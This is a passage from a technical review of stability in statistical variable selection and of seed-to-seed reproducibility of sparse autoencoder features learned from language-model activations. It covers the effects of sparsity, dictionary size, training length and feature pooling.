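Zhang and colleagues tested a version that adds the most stable variable at each step. They simulated 500 data sets with 200 variables, some of them in clusters and some in blocks where one variable was almost exactly the sum of several others. Assigning variables to clusters can easily miss the redundancy in these blocks. They used best-subset regression as the selector and tuned each method for its lowest prediction error.

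| Method | Prediction error | True discoveries | False discoveries | Stability of final lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best subset alone | 0.19 | 12.10 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Stability selection | 0.34 | 9.90 | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Cluster selection (one member each) | 0.26 | 11.01 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Subspace selection | 0.19 | 11.51 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

Stability selection made the fewest false discoveries, but its output was the least stable, scoring slightly below the selector it was supposed to stabilise. With the lasso as the selector, all three resampling methods raised stability from 0.73 to between 0.86 and 0.89, and the differences among them were small compared with their variation. The stability column measures overlap between subspaces, which the new method targets. An index that required the same variables to be selected each time could rank the methods differently.

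Zhang and colleagues also analysed 189 breast tumours with 1,111 gene probes, using the activity of the gene ESR1 as the outcome. Ordinary stability selection seldom selected anything. Repeated runs of the subspace method on the full data produced 45 different stable lists, one of which had six genes. Each list is short, but few readers will want to compare 45 of them, so Zhang and colleagues add a search that summarises which variables can replace each other. The best substitutes were often different probes for the same gene.

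### Choosing what to report

The example of Adrian and colleagues, with six equally good pairs, makes it easier to see what the analyst is choosing between.

| Method | What it reports | What may change in a new sample |
|---|---|---|
| One lasso fit | One pair, such as $x_1$ and $x_4$ | Either variable |
| Stability selection, threshold 0.9 | Nothing | Little |
| Stability selection, threshold 0.2 | All five variables | Little |
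| Cluster selection, one member each | One pair | Either variable |
| Cluster selection, averages | One average of two variables and one of three | Little, if the clusters are right |
| Inflated argmax or repeated subspace selection | Up to six pairs | Little, if the search finds all six |

No method in the table reliably selects the same pair of individual variables, because the data contain almost no information about which pair is right. When predictors are redundant, an analyst can have a short answer that may change or a longer or coarser one that is stable. A fixed rule, such as always keeping the cheaper measurement, would make the short list repeatable but wouldn't show that the chosen variable matters more than its duplicate.

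The right choice depends on how the reader will use the selection. A hospital that wants to predict relapse from as few measurements as possible can use one member of each cluster, since a substitute would predict about as well. A biologist deciding which gene to disable in an experiment needs to see the substitutes, because a near-duplicate in the data may play a different role in the cell. For the biologist, the analyst could report one variable from each cluster, list its substitutes, and give the cluster's selection share.

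## Choosing how sparse to make a learned dictionary

Anyone who trains an SAE has to decide how many features may be active at once, which rule selects them, how large the dictionary is and how long to train. These choices all affect how much of the dictionary is learned again when training is repeated with a different random seed.

### How much of a dictionary comes back

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of a feedforward block in the language model Pythia-160M. The runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in seed. Under their strict matching rule, two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B comes from much larger SAEs, with about 131,000 features. Their research group, EleutherAI, had earlier published 53% for what appears to be the same Pythia experiment, so these percentages may be uncertain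 by about ten points.

When Paulo and Belrose compared nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight, so the same features must be going unmatched repeatedly. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that keeps falling. Adding more seeds probably wouldn't produce matches for all of these features.

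Reusing a seed can hide poor reproducibility. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, started from the same seed. They suspect the shared seed helped another group match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

Song and colleagues reported a consistency of about 0.80 for Pythia-160M, which sounds almost twice as good as 42%. The two experiments differ in several ways:

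| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Output of the sixth feedforward block | Running total of all blocks' outputs, after layer 8 |
| Dictionary size | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Score | Share of features that match in both encoder and decoder | Average decoder cosine of matched pairs |

Part of the gap comes from the score, which is an average cosine rather than a share of features and ignores the encoder. But the dictionaries also seem to differ. In Paulo and Belrose's SAEs, average similarity was 0.72 for pairs where the encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the average over the whole dictionary must be below 0.72. In Song and colleagues' SAEs, 83% of the matched pairs had a decoder cosine above 0.58.

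Training length can't explain the difference, because longer training raises the overlap and Song and colleagues used only one sixteenth as many tokens. Their smaller dictionary is a more likely reason. Their score also comes from the most consistent setting they tried, $k=20$. The different location in the model may matter too.

### Fewer active features, more recurrence

Gerasimov and colleagues isolate the effect of sparsity by varying only $k$ in TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, with a dictionary of 16,384 features. A feature is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

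| $k$ | Explained variance | Stable share | Unstable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.862 | 0.619 | 0.053 |
| 48 | 0.882 | 0.560 | 0.080 |
| 64 | 0.892 | 0.522 | 0.098 |
| 80 | 0.902 | 0.499 | 0.118 |

The sparsest SAE is the most reproducible. Going from 80 active features to 32 adds almost 2,000 stable features to the dictionary and removes more than half of the unstable ones. It also raises the unexplained variance from 9.8% to 13.8%.

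Sparser dictionaries are also more stable under other sparsity rules, though the gain is sometimes small. With the L1 penalty, the stable share rises from 0.764 to 0.810 as the average number of active features falls from 91 to 62. With JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold, it rises only from 0.602 to 0.624 as the number falls from 93 to 29. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit on active features reduces the number of equally good solutions that training can reach.

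Lim and colleagues found a much steeper drop in Pythia-70M. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on a billion tokens, using three seeds for each $k$.

| $k$ | Stable share | Features that never fired |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 0.17% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 1.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 69.3% |

Most of the dictionary at $k=256$ was dead, and dead features are unlikely to match anything. But they don't explain the whole collapse in stability, because only about 16% of the features that did fire were stable. Lim and colleagues conclude that stability does fall as $k$ rises.

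The result in the last row can't be attributed to sparsity alone, though. Only about 2,500 features ever fired, and each token activated 256 of them, so a working feature was active on about a tenth of tokens on average, which is hardly sparse. The number of dead features is also odd, since a larger $k$ lets more features through on each token, and it may point to a problem with training at that setting. The drop from 64.2% to 55.7% is better evidence because nearly all the features in those two dictionaries were alive. It is also about the size of the drop in GPT-2.

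### What reproducibility costs in reconstruction

When the number of active features is similar, the rule for selecting them matters more than $k$ did in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several rules on the same layer. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$ at once.

| Rule | Active features | Explained variance | Stable share | Unstable share |
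|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.810 | 0.003 |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 0.716 | 0.028 |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 0.620 | 0.034 |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 0.522 | 0.098 |

No rule in the table beats another on both explained variance and stable share. All four are about equally sparse, so the tradeoff here is between reproducibility and reconstruction.

A practical way to choose is to decide how much explained variance the work needs and then take the most stable SAE that reaches it. With a limit of 64 active features, the choices are:

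- **At least 0.83:** the L1 SAE, with 81% of its features stable.
- **At least 0.85:** HierarchicalTopK, with 72%.
- **At least 0.88:** JumpReLU, with 62%.
- **At least 0.89:** TopK, with 52%.

An analyst who can read a few more features per token would do better with JumpReLU at 93 active features than with TopK at 64. JumpReLU explains more of the variance (0.902) and has a higher stable share (0.602). TopK with 80 active features explains the same variance as JumpReLU with 93, but its stable share is only 0.499. In this case, giving up some sparsity improves both reconstruction and reproducibility if the analyst also switches from TopK to JumpReLU, whereas raising $k$ under TopK would improve only reconstruction.

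BatchTopK, which applies its limit per batch, gives almost identical results to TopK (0.892 explained and 0.523 stable). Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that the hard limit itself makes TopK so sensitive to the seed. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between seeds with L1 penalties than with TopK at matched sparsity. They say that the loss of any SAE has many local optima, and that TopK may worsen the sensitivity because its output jumps when one feature overtakes another.

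The L1 SAE reconstructs poorly, but some of the error may be repairable because the L1 penalty could be shrinking feature strengths even where the feature directions are right.

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. On Pythia-160M, their consistency score was 0.82 for TopK, 0.74 for Gated SAEs (which decide separately whether a feature fires and how strongly), 0.49 for JumpReLU and 0.47 for the L1 SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, TopK again scored highest (0.79) and the L1 SAE lowest (0.57). But each type of SAE was run at the setting that made it most consistent, so they were not compared at equal sparsity. The L1 SAEs on Pythia also had many features that seldom or never fired, which lowered their average score. The L1 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues had almost no unstable features, so they can't have had many that seldom or never fired. An analyst who picks an L1 penalty for its reproducibility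 should therefore first check that most of the dictionary is in use.

Changing the loss has a similar price. Ordinary squared error gives most weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. Gerasimov and colleagues tried

$$r^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}r,$$

where $r$ is the reconstruction error, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $\lambda$ is a small constant. With $\alpha=0$ this is the ordinary loss, and raising $\alpha$ towards 1 gives more weight to the quieter directions. It reduced the share of unstable features but made explained variance much worse. That was to be expected, since explained variance is based on the ordinary loss.

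### How sparsity can make a code unique

We have a mathematical reason to expect sparser explanations to be more reproducible. Suppose we know the dictionary $D$ and want a code $z$ that reproduces an activation $x$ exactly, so that $x=Dz$. If there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many codes will in general do this, but limiting the number of active features can leave only one.

Suppose a dictionary has three features in a plane, $d_1=(1,0)$, $d_2=(0,1)$ and $d_3=(0.6,0.8)$, and the activation is $x=(3,4)$. If only one feature may be active, the only exact code is $5d_3$. If two may be active, $3d_1+4d_2$ is also exact, and it shares no features with $5d_3$.

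The general condition uses the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its features that are linearly dependent (meaning that one of them is a combination of the others). In the example the spark is 3. As *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains, a code with at most $k$ active features is unique if

$$\operatorname{spark}(D)>2k .$$

If two such codes gave the same activation, their difference would have at most $2k$ nonzero entries, and $D$ would map it to zero. The features at those entries would then be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

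A smaller $k$ makes the condition easier to meet. Any $n+1$ vectors in $n$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark can be at most $n+1$. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so the condition can hold only if $k$ is at most 256. The SAEs from Lim and colleagues that hardly repeated at all used $k=256$.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible, so mathematicians often use a cruder quantity, the coherence $\mu$. This is the largest absolute cosine between any two features. Any group of fewer than $1+1/\mu$ features is linearly independent, so codes are unique if

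$$2k<1+\frac1\mu .$$

With a coherence of 0.1, this test guarantees uniqueness for up to five active features. It's far too strict for real SAEs. Any 16,384 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least about 0.035, so the test can't guarantee uniqueness for more than 14 active features. The codes may still be unique at $k=32$ or $k=64$.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use a condition that an analyst can check. The restricted isometry property requires that

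$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2\le\|Dz\|^2\le(1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sparse code $z$ and some small $\delta$. In other words, any small group of features must be nearly perpendicular. A large dictionary has far too many groups to test, so Nelson and colleagues test only those that come up in practice. They take the features active on one input together with those active on another, and require the property to hold for nearly all such combinations. If it does, and the other conditions of their theorem hold, different encoders must give nearly the same codes on data of that kind.

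They also prove that a reproducible dictionary doesn't guarantee reproducible feature activations. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well but activate different features on the same inputs, as with the two codes for $(3,4)$. An analyst who reports which features explain a particular output should therefore compare both dictionaries and active features across runs.

### From a unique code to a unique dictionary

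An SAE has to learn its dictionary too, and *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning* (2014) notes that recovering an unknown dictionary has proved much harder than finding sparse codes in a known one. At best, the learned dictionary is unique up to the order and scale of its features.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, gave conditions under which the data determine the directions of a dictionary's features. The data must contain enough different combinations of features. Suppose two features are active on each input. If features A and B always appear together, we can identify only the plane that contains both, and many pairs of directions span that plane. If A also appears with C on other inputs, we can identify a second plane, and A lies along the line where the two planes cross.

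Nelson and colleagues similarly assume that, for every feature, there is some chance of finding two inputs that share that feature and no other. This means that no two features can always occur together.

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that says how much data would be enough. If two dictionaries meet the spark condition and both reproduce a suitable set of examples exactly with $k$ active features, they must be the same up to order and scale. The set needs

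$$n=k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

examples, where $m$ is the dictionary size. With 16 features and $k=3$, that comes to 940,800 examples. With 16,384 features and $k=64$, it comes to about $10^{363}$. No one will ever have that much data, but the theorem gives a sufficient amount, and training can succeed with far less. In a test with 16 true features, three of them active at a time, TopK SAEs trained on only 50,000 examples matched the true dictionary with a score of 0.97. L1 SAEs scored 0.63.

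Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards the theorem's conditions. TopK fixes the number of active features, and training reduces the reconstruction error. The spark condition follows if decoding any sparse code and then encoding the result returns the original code. Two different codes could then never produce the same activation, because the encoder would have to return both.

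To guarantee the round trip, though, they assume that reconstruction is perfect and that the training data contains every possible sparse code. No finite data set can contain them all, because there are infinitely many, and Song and colleagues accept that diverse data can only approximate this condition. Reconstruction is also imperfect in practice. Even the GPT-2 SAEs with $k=80$ left 9.8% of the variance unexplained. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends results of this kind to noisy signals, but with noise the dictionary is only approximately unique.

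### Why real activations may not qualify

Many of the concepts that language models represent are special cases of broader ones. Every violin is a musical instrument, so a feature for violins would be active only when the feature for instruments was active too. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that standard dictionary learning can't have such a pair at an optimum. Two features can coexist there only if each varies enough while the other is off, and the violin feature never varies while the instrument feature is off. The dictionary instead moves towards features that exclude each other, such as "violin" and "other instruments". A broad concept can be divided like this in many ways, which may be one reason different seeds give different features. The theory describes dictionary learning in general, and its experiments use small artificial data sets.

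*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that features are easier to recover when they are sparse and don't overlap. If too many of the true features are active at once, the SAE may learn weakened versions of some and miss others.

Nelson and colleagues describe three further problems with standard SAEs:

- **Opposite features.** Feature strengths can't be negative under ReLU or TopK, so a dictionary often needs one feature for a direction and another for its opposite. Such a pair has a coherence close to 1, at which the coherence condition guarantees nothing.
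- **Untested dictionaries.** Researchers know little about whether trained dictionaries meet conditions like the restricted isometry property.
- **Simple encoders.** An SAE computes its codes in a single, nearly linear step. Finding the best sparse code is a hard problem even with a known dictionary, and a simple encoder may not be able to solve it.

Uniqueness is also a property of the best solution, and two runs can stop at different local optima before they reach it.

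Nelson and colleagues remove the need for opposite pairs by keeping the $k$ features with the largest absolute strengths and allowing negative values. With this and other small changes to the architecture and training, their SAEs had lower reconstruction error than standard TopK SAEs and were more stable. So the tradeoff with reconstruction in the GPT-2 table isn't inevitable, and may partly reflect the designs that Gerasimov and colleagues compared.

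### When a dictionary is too sparse

A sparser dictionary is not always more reproducible. If an activation contains ten features and the SAE can use only five, it has to merge some and ignore others, and it can do this in many ways.

Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with $k$ between 2 and 16 on artificial data in which exactly eight of 40 features were active on each input. They then measured how well each learned dictionary matched the true one. The match was best at $k=8$ and got worse quickly below 8 and slowly above it. If in doubt, they recommend setting $k$ to about 1.2 to 1.5 times the suspected true number of active features.

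This advice is tentative. Unique codes at $k=8$ would have required a spark above 16, but the artificial inputs had only eight dimensions, so the spark was at most 9. The peak at $k=8$ therefore doesn't follow from the uniqueness theorem, and we can't be sure it would appear in a language model with hundreds of dimensions. The experiment also measured agreement with the true features, not between seeds.

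Their results on real models suggest that the best $k$ varies. TopK was most consistent at $k=20$ on Pythia-160M, the lowest value they tried, but at $k=80$ on Gemma-2-2B, ahead of 20 and 40. The Gemma dictionary had four times as many features but was also trained on 500 million tokens, so at a small $k$ many of its features may have received too little training to converge.

Since no one knows the true number of active features in a language model, Song and colleagues suggest training several seeds at each of several values of $k$. Good reconstruction with low consistency across seeds is a sign that $k$ is too high, while poor reconstruction with high consistency is a sign that it is too low, because the runs consistently learn an incomplete set of features.

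### Dictionary size

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less between seeds. EleutherAI's earlier post reports that more than 30% of 131,000 features failed to match, even under a looser definition of a match that ignores how similar the matched features are.

Gerasimov and colleagues found no such uniform trend when they trained TopK SAEs of three sizes on three layers of each of three models. The table gives the stable share.

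| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 0.339 | 0.356 | 0.387 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 0.447 | 0.440 | 0.432 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 0.484 | 0.470 | 0.433 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.421 | 0.558 | 0.634 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 0.513 | 0.569 | 0.316 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 0.461 | 0.527 | 0.456 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 7 | 0.653 | 0.647 | 0.588 |
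| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 0.563 | 0.548 | 0.482 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 0.681 | 0.629 | 0.509 |

The largest dictionary has a lower stable share than the smallest in seven of the nine rows, but some of the differences are tiny. In layer 4 of GPT-2 and Pythia, larger dictionaries are more stable. In layer 7 of Pythia, the unstable share rises from 0.096 to 0.468 at the last doubling, but the next row has no comparable jump. Small differences in this table mean little. For layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 features, the stable share is 0.447 here and 0.522 in the comparison of rules, and this gap is larger than the one between $k=32$ and $k=48$. It's safer to compare SAEs only within the same set of runs.

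As a dictionary grows, the number of stable features can rise even while their share falls. In layer 18 of Gemma, the stable share falls from 0.681 to 0.509, but the number of stable features rises from about 11,000 to about 33,000. A large dictionary may therefore suit an analyst who can train with several seeds and will keep only the features that recur. Someone with a single run can't compare seeds to identify those features, so a smaller dictionary is often safer.

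Song and colleagues use artificial data to show that a dictionary can be too small as well as too large. With 80 entries for 800 true features, each run could learn only some of the features, and the dictionaries from different runs matched one another with a score of only 0.60. More frequent groups of features took up more than their share of the entries, and the SAE recovered them better. The same dictionary can therefore have too many entries for common concepts and too few for rare ones.

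Larger dictionaries seem less reproducible partly because they are undertrained. With 64 features active per token, the average feature fires on 0.39% of tokens in a dictionary of 16,384 features, but on only 0.1% in a dictionary of 65,536. The larger dictionary therefore needs four times as many tokens for its average feature to fire the same number of times. On one layer of Pythia-410M, Liu found that dictionaries of very different sizes all reached a similar level of agreement relative to chance once they had trained for long enough. This removed an apparent limit on the size of reproducible dictionaries.

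### Training length

Reconstruction error is a poor guide to when an SAE has finished training. For SAEs trained on Liu's small transformer, which performs arithmetic modulo 113, the error levelled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data). At that point, features from different seeds were no more similar than random directions, and their similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

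*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same problem when computing power limits training. Reconstruction could look complete while the similarity of decoder directions was within 1.5% of the level expected by chance. Longer training made the directions agree, but agreement on when features fire and on their effects took even longer.

Language-model SAEs become much more stable early in training. In Lim and colleagues' runs with $k=64$, counting only features that were clearly stable or clearly unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. At $k=256$, it stayed near zero throughout, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain that result, at least up to a billion tokens.

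More training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main GPT-2 SAEs, with $k=64$, on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features fell quickly at first, then flattened out at about 8%. It was 9.8% at one billion tokens, so the last tenfold increase in training cut it by less than a fifth. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

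For a language model, it is sensible to train SAEs from at least two seeds, save them at regular intervals and continue until the similarity between them stops rising. Comparing values of $k$ before that point could favor whichever value learns fastest. If the similarity levels off too low, a lower $k$ or a different selection rule is more likely to help than training on another billion tokens.

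## Handling dictionary features that do not recur

Even a well-chosen dictionary has features that don't recur when the seed changes. For their main GPT-2 experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in seed. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group, about a tenth of the dictionary, reappeared in almost none.

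When a feature in an explanation does not recur across SAE training runs, an analyst can drop it, replace it with something that does recur, or train the SAE differently. The right choice depends on what the feature contributes to the explanation and why it is missing from other runs.

### What unstable features contribute

Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and rarely fire very strongly. Many unstable features respond to spelling patterns, such as words that start with "Tro" or contain "cran". Stable features more often respond to phrases such as "no longer", or to a grammatical class such as reflexive pronouns.

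Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much stable and unstable features matter by switching off random sets of each in separate tests. They recorded the fall in explained variance and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token when the damaged reconstruction replaced its own activation. They switched off four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are less active. By firing rate alone, this removes about 1.6 times as many activations as switching off the stable features ($4\times0.18$ against $0.44$). Even so, losing the unstable features barely changed explained variance and made predictions only slightly worse, while losing the stable ones did far more harm.

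These are averages over ordinary web text, so a feature that fires on one token in 550 can't change them much, even if it has a large effect where it fires. A researcher can therefore ignore most unstable features when explaining GPT-2's general behaviour, but not when looking for a rare behaviour.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest using stability across seeds to decide which features to trust. One control supports this, because the share of stable features fell sharply when they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing.

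### One region, different axes

An unstable feature could be noise, or it could be part of a structure that every run finds but splits into different features. For example, suppose one SAE describes points in a plane with axes that point east and north, and another uses northeast and northwest. A point 3 steps east and 4 steps north is also about 4.95 steps northeast and 0.71 steps northwest. Both pairs of axes describe the point exactly, and nothing in the plane makes one pair better.

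A set of axes is called a basis, so this is known as basis ambiguity. In the plane, the cosine between an axis and its nearest counterpart is 0.71, which just passes the usual test for a match. In three dimensions, every match can fail. The axes

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

are perpendicular and span the same space as the ordinary ones, but no cosine between the two sets is above 0.67. At a cut-off of 0.7, none of the three features would count as recurring.

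Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their GPT-2 dictionaries in three ways.

They first measured how many dimensions the unstable features occupy, using the effective rank, $\exp(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k)$, where $p_k$ is the $k$th singular value of the feature matrix divided by the sum of all its singular values. A set that uses three directions equally has an effective rank of 3. For equal numbers of features, the effective rank was about 500 for unstable features and 620 for stable ones, out of 768 dimensions.

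They then took the main directions of the unstable features in one run and found that these directions captured almost as much of another run's unstable features as of their own run's.

Finally, they trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions alone. Its F1 score was roughly 0.7 both on the seed it was trained on and on a different one.

Together these results suggest that unstable features come from a region of the space that the runs share. But that region spans 500 of the 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain 65% of any feature's squared length on average, so overlap between two such regions is weak evidence unless it clearly exceeds 65%. The classifier is better evidence, because it shows that the region differs from where the other features lie. Even then, a reader learns almost nothing about what a feature does from being told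 that it belongs to such a large region.

### A test with known features

To check that basis ambiguity can make features unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features at equal strength. They used several seeds to train TopK SAEs on this data.

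The SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions poorly. Their span was still more similar across seeds than expected by chance, so the runs shared some structure even where the individual features differed.

But rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation. The 0.7 test counts two directions as a match if they are within about 46 degrees of each other, so two random directions in a plane match about 25% of the time. If each run learned just five features, at random angles in the plane, a given feature would have a match in 77% of the other runs. With 20 features, it would almost always have one. A reappearance rate of a quarter therefore suggests that many of the learned features pointed partly out of the plane, or that few of them lay in it.

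Gerasimov and colleagues also recovered many of the true directions. They took inputs on which exactly one unstable feature fired and subtracted everything the SAE had attributed to its other features. What remained was close to one of the 20 true features, and they grouped these remainders to find the directions. The method required knowing how many true features there were. Putting the recovered directions back into the SAE and retraining its encoder did not improve explained variance.

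The experiment shows that a low-dimensional region is enough to produce unstable features. As Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

### Concepts that have no natural pieces

Some concepts may not divide into single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied activations from Llama 3.1 8B for concepts that vary continuously. The days of the week, for example, form a ring and colours form a curved surface, both smooth shapes known as manifolds. Moving an activation along the path from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly.

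An SAE can represent a manifold in two main ways. A small fixed group of features can act as axes that span the space containing the manifold, or each feature can cover one stretch of it, like a tile. Many different sets of axes or tiles describe the same manifold equally well, and Bhalla and colleagues offer this as a reason why SAEs trained with different seeds learn different features. Their main experiments examine how individual SAEs represent manifolds, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

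Sparsity affects whether an SAE splits a concept into many features or represents it by combining a few. Suppose a concept's points form a ring in a plane. If only one feature can be active at a time, eight evenly spaced features lose up to 15% of a point's squared length. Sixteen lose up to 4%, and no finite number brings the loss to zero for every point. If two features can be active together, four features, one for each direction along two axes, reproduce every point exactly. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves more generally that an SAE allowed fewer active features than a concept has dimensions must keep splitting the concept into more pieces to reduce its error.

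In artificial data with known manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues found that compact groups formed best at an intermediate $k$. When $k$ was too small, the SAE broke each manifold into unrelated pieces, and when it was too large, many redundant features fired at once. The SAEs they trained on Llama were closer to the second case, and reconstructing a manifold took far more features than it had dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs learned some features for the final digit, which fired on one year in every ten, and others for the decade.

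Sparsity can also make an SAE combine concepts that the model represents separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination, and describe it with one. The larger dictionary gives the sparser explanation, but its "blue square" feature combines a colour and a shape that the network represents separately.

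To look for such compounds, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 features, which rewrote each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, German and several others. The simpler directions explained only 55% of the variation in the original ones. Leask and colleagues also moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found that some added information the smaller dictionary lacked. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of basic features, and advise choosing the size to suit the task.

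Many of a dictionary's features may still recur in dictionaries of other sizes. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 87% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in another seed, and about 73% had a match in every larger dictionary tested. For SAEs of size 32,768, the figures were 54.5% and 49%. Those larger SAEs also had twice as many active features, so dictionary size may not explain the whole drop.

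### Predicting stability from a single run

The response that takes the least compute is to estimate which features would recur, without training another SAE to check. Lim and colleagues computed six statistics for each feature of a single SAE and trained a classifier to separate stable features from unstable ones. They measured its success by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random stable feature above a random unstable one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

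| Statistic | AUROC on its own |
|---|---|
| Crowding: average cosine with the ten nearest features in the same dictionary | 0.816 |
| Rise in reconstruction error without the feature | 0.802 |
| Average strength when active | 0.780 |
| Length of the encoder direction | 0.614 |
| Firing frequency | 0.610 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 |
| All six together | 0.869 |

These are results for Pythia-70M with $k=64$. At $k=256$, where hardly any features were stable, the full classifier reached only 0.708.

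Lim and colleagues were surprised that features in crowded regions recurred across runs more often than isolated ones. They had expected every run to learn an isolated direction, and runs to differ more in crowded regions because crowding would leave more freedom in the choice of axes. They suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts, for which every run learns many features.

Stable features are unlikely to be matching by chance, even though a crowded region offers more possible matches. If they were, a feature would often fall between two features of the other dictionary and fire about equally like both. In the earlier check on firing patterns, stable features agreed closely only with their best match, and the agreement was even closer in the most crowded regions. The check didn't include unstable features, so it remains open whether they are different axes for a shared region.

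Teaching the classifier which features are stable requires training SAEs with several seeds once, after which it can work on other models. A classifier trained on Pythia-70M scored 0.819 on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.831 for one trained on Pythia-410M's own features. On GPT-2 it scored 0.772, compared with 0.823 for one trained on GPT-2's own features, but only after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range. Without rescaling it scored 0.414, worse than guessing. A classifier trained on features from early in an SAE's training was also much less accurate on features from later in training, with an AUROC of 0.697.

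The published scores may make the task look easier than it is. Lim and colleagues left out features that matched in only one of the two other seeds and features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. An analyst can't leave out the borderline cases in advance. The method is also untested on other kinds of SAE. It is a sensible way to decide which features to check first, but a feature that an important conclusion depends on still needs to be checked against a second seed.

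### Pooling features from several seeds

With several trained SAEs, an analyst can build a new dictionary out of the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. Train SAEs from several seeds.
2. Go through all their features and keep each one only if its cosine with every feature already kept is below 0.7.
3. Estimate how often each of the remaining features reappears across the runs.
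4. Start a new SAE with the 16,384 most recurrent features and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, with the same number of features active on each input and far fewer unstable features. An SAE built from the least recurrent features did worse than one started from random weights and given the same short training. Four source SAEs were enough for highly recurrent features to dominate the new dictionary.

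Performance on other tests changed little. The score for predicting a label from a single feature rose from 0.656 to 0.673. Two other scores fell, one from 0.269 to 0.258 and the other from 0.107 to 0.090. Both measure how precisely an analyst can remove a concept by switching off features.

This result is the basis for the claim that stability and explained variance need not trade off. Gerasimov and colleagues limit the claim to dictionaries pooled from several runs, and say the result doesn't show that a single training run could be equally stable without worse reconstruction. Pooling also requires more computing power, since training four seeds takes four times as much as training one.

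The brief final training also made some features less recurrent. All the selected features started with a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3, but some fell below that as the SAE's reconstruction improved. Less stable directions therefore seem to help with reconstruction. An analyst should measure stability again after the final training, preferably against seeds that didn't contribute to the pool, because a feature can easily look more reliable than it is when there are only a few source runs.

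Combining whole SAEs is simpler but makes explanations less sparse. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tests naive bagging, which averages the reconstructions of SAEs trained with different seeds. The ensemble was more stable than one larger SAE but reconstructed worse on two of the three language models. Each SAE also adds its own active features, so with eight SAEs and 64 active features in each, the reader has up to 512 to interpret.

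### Changing the training

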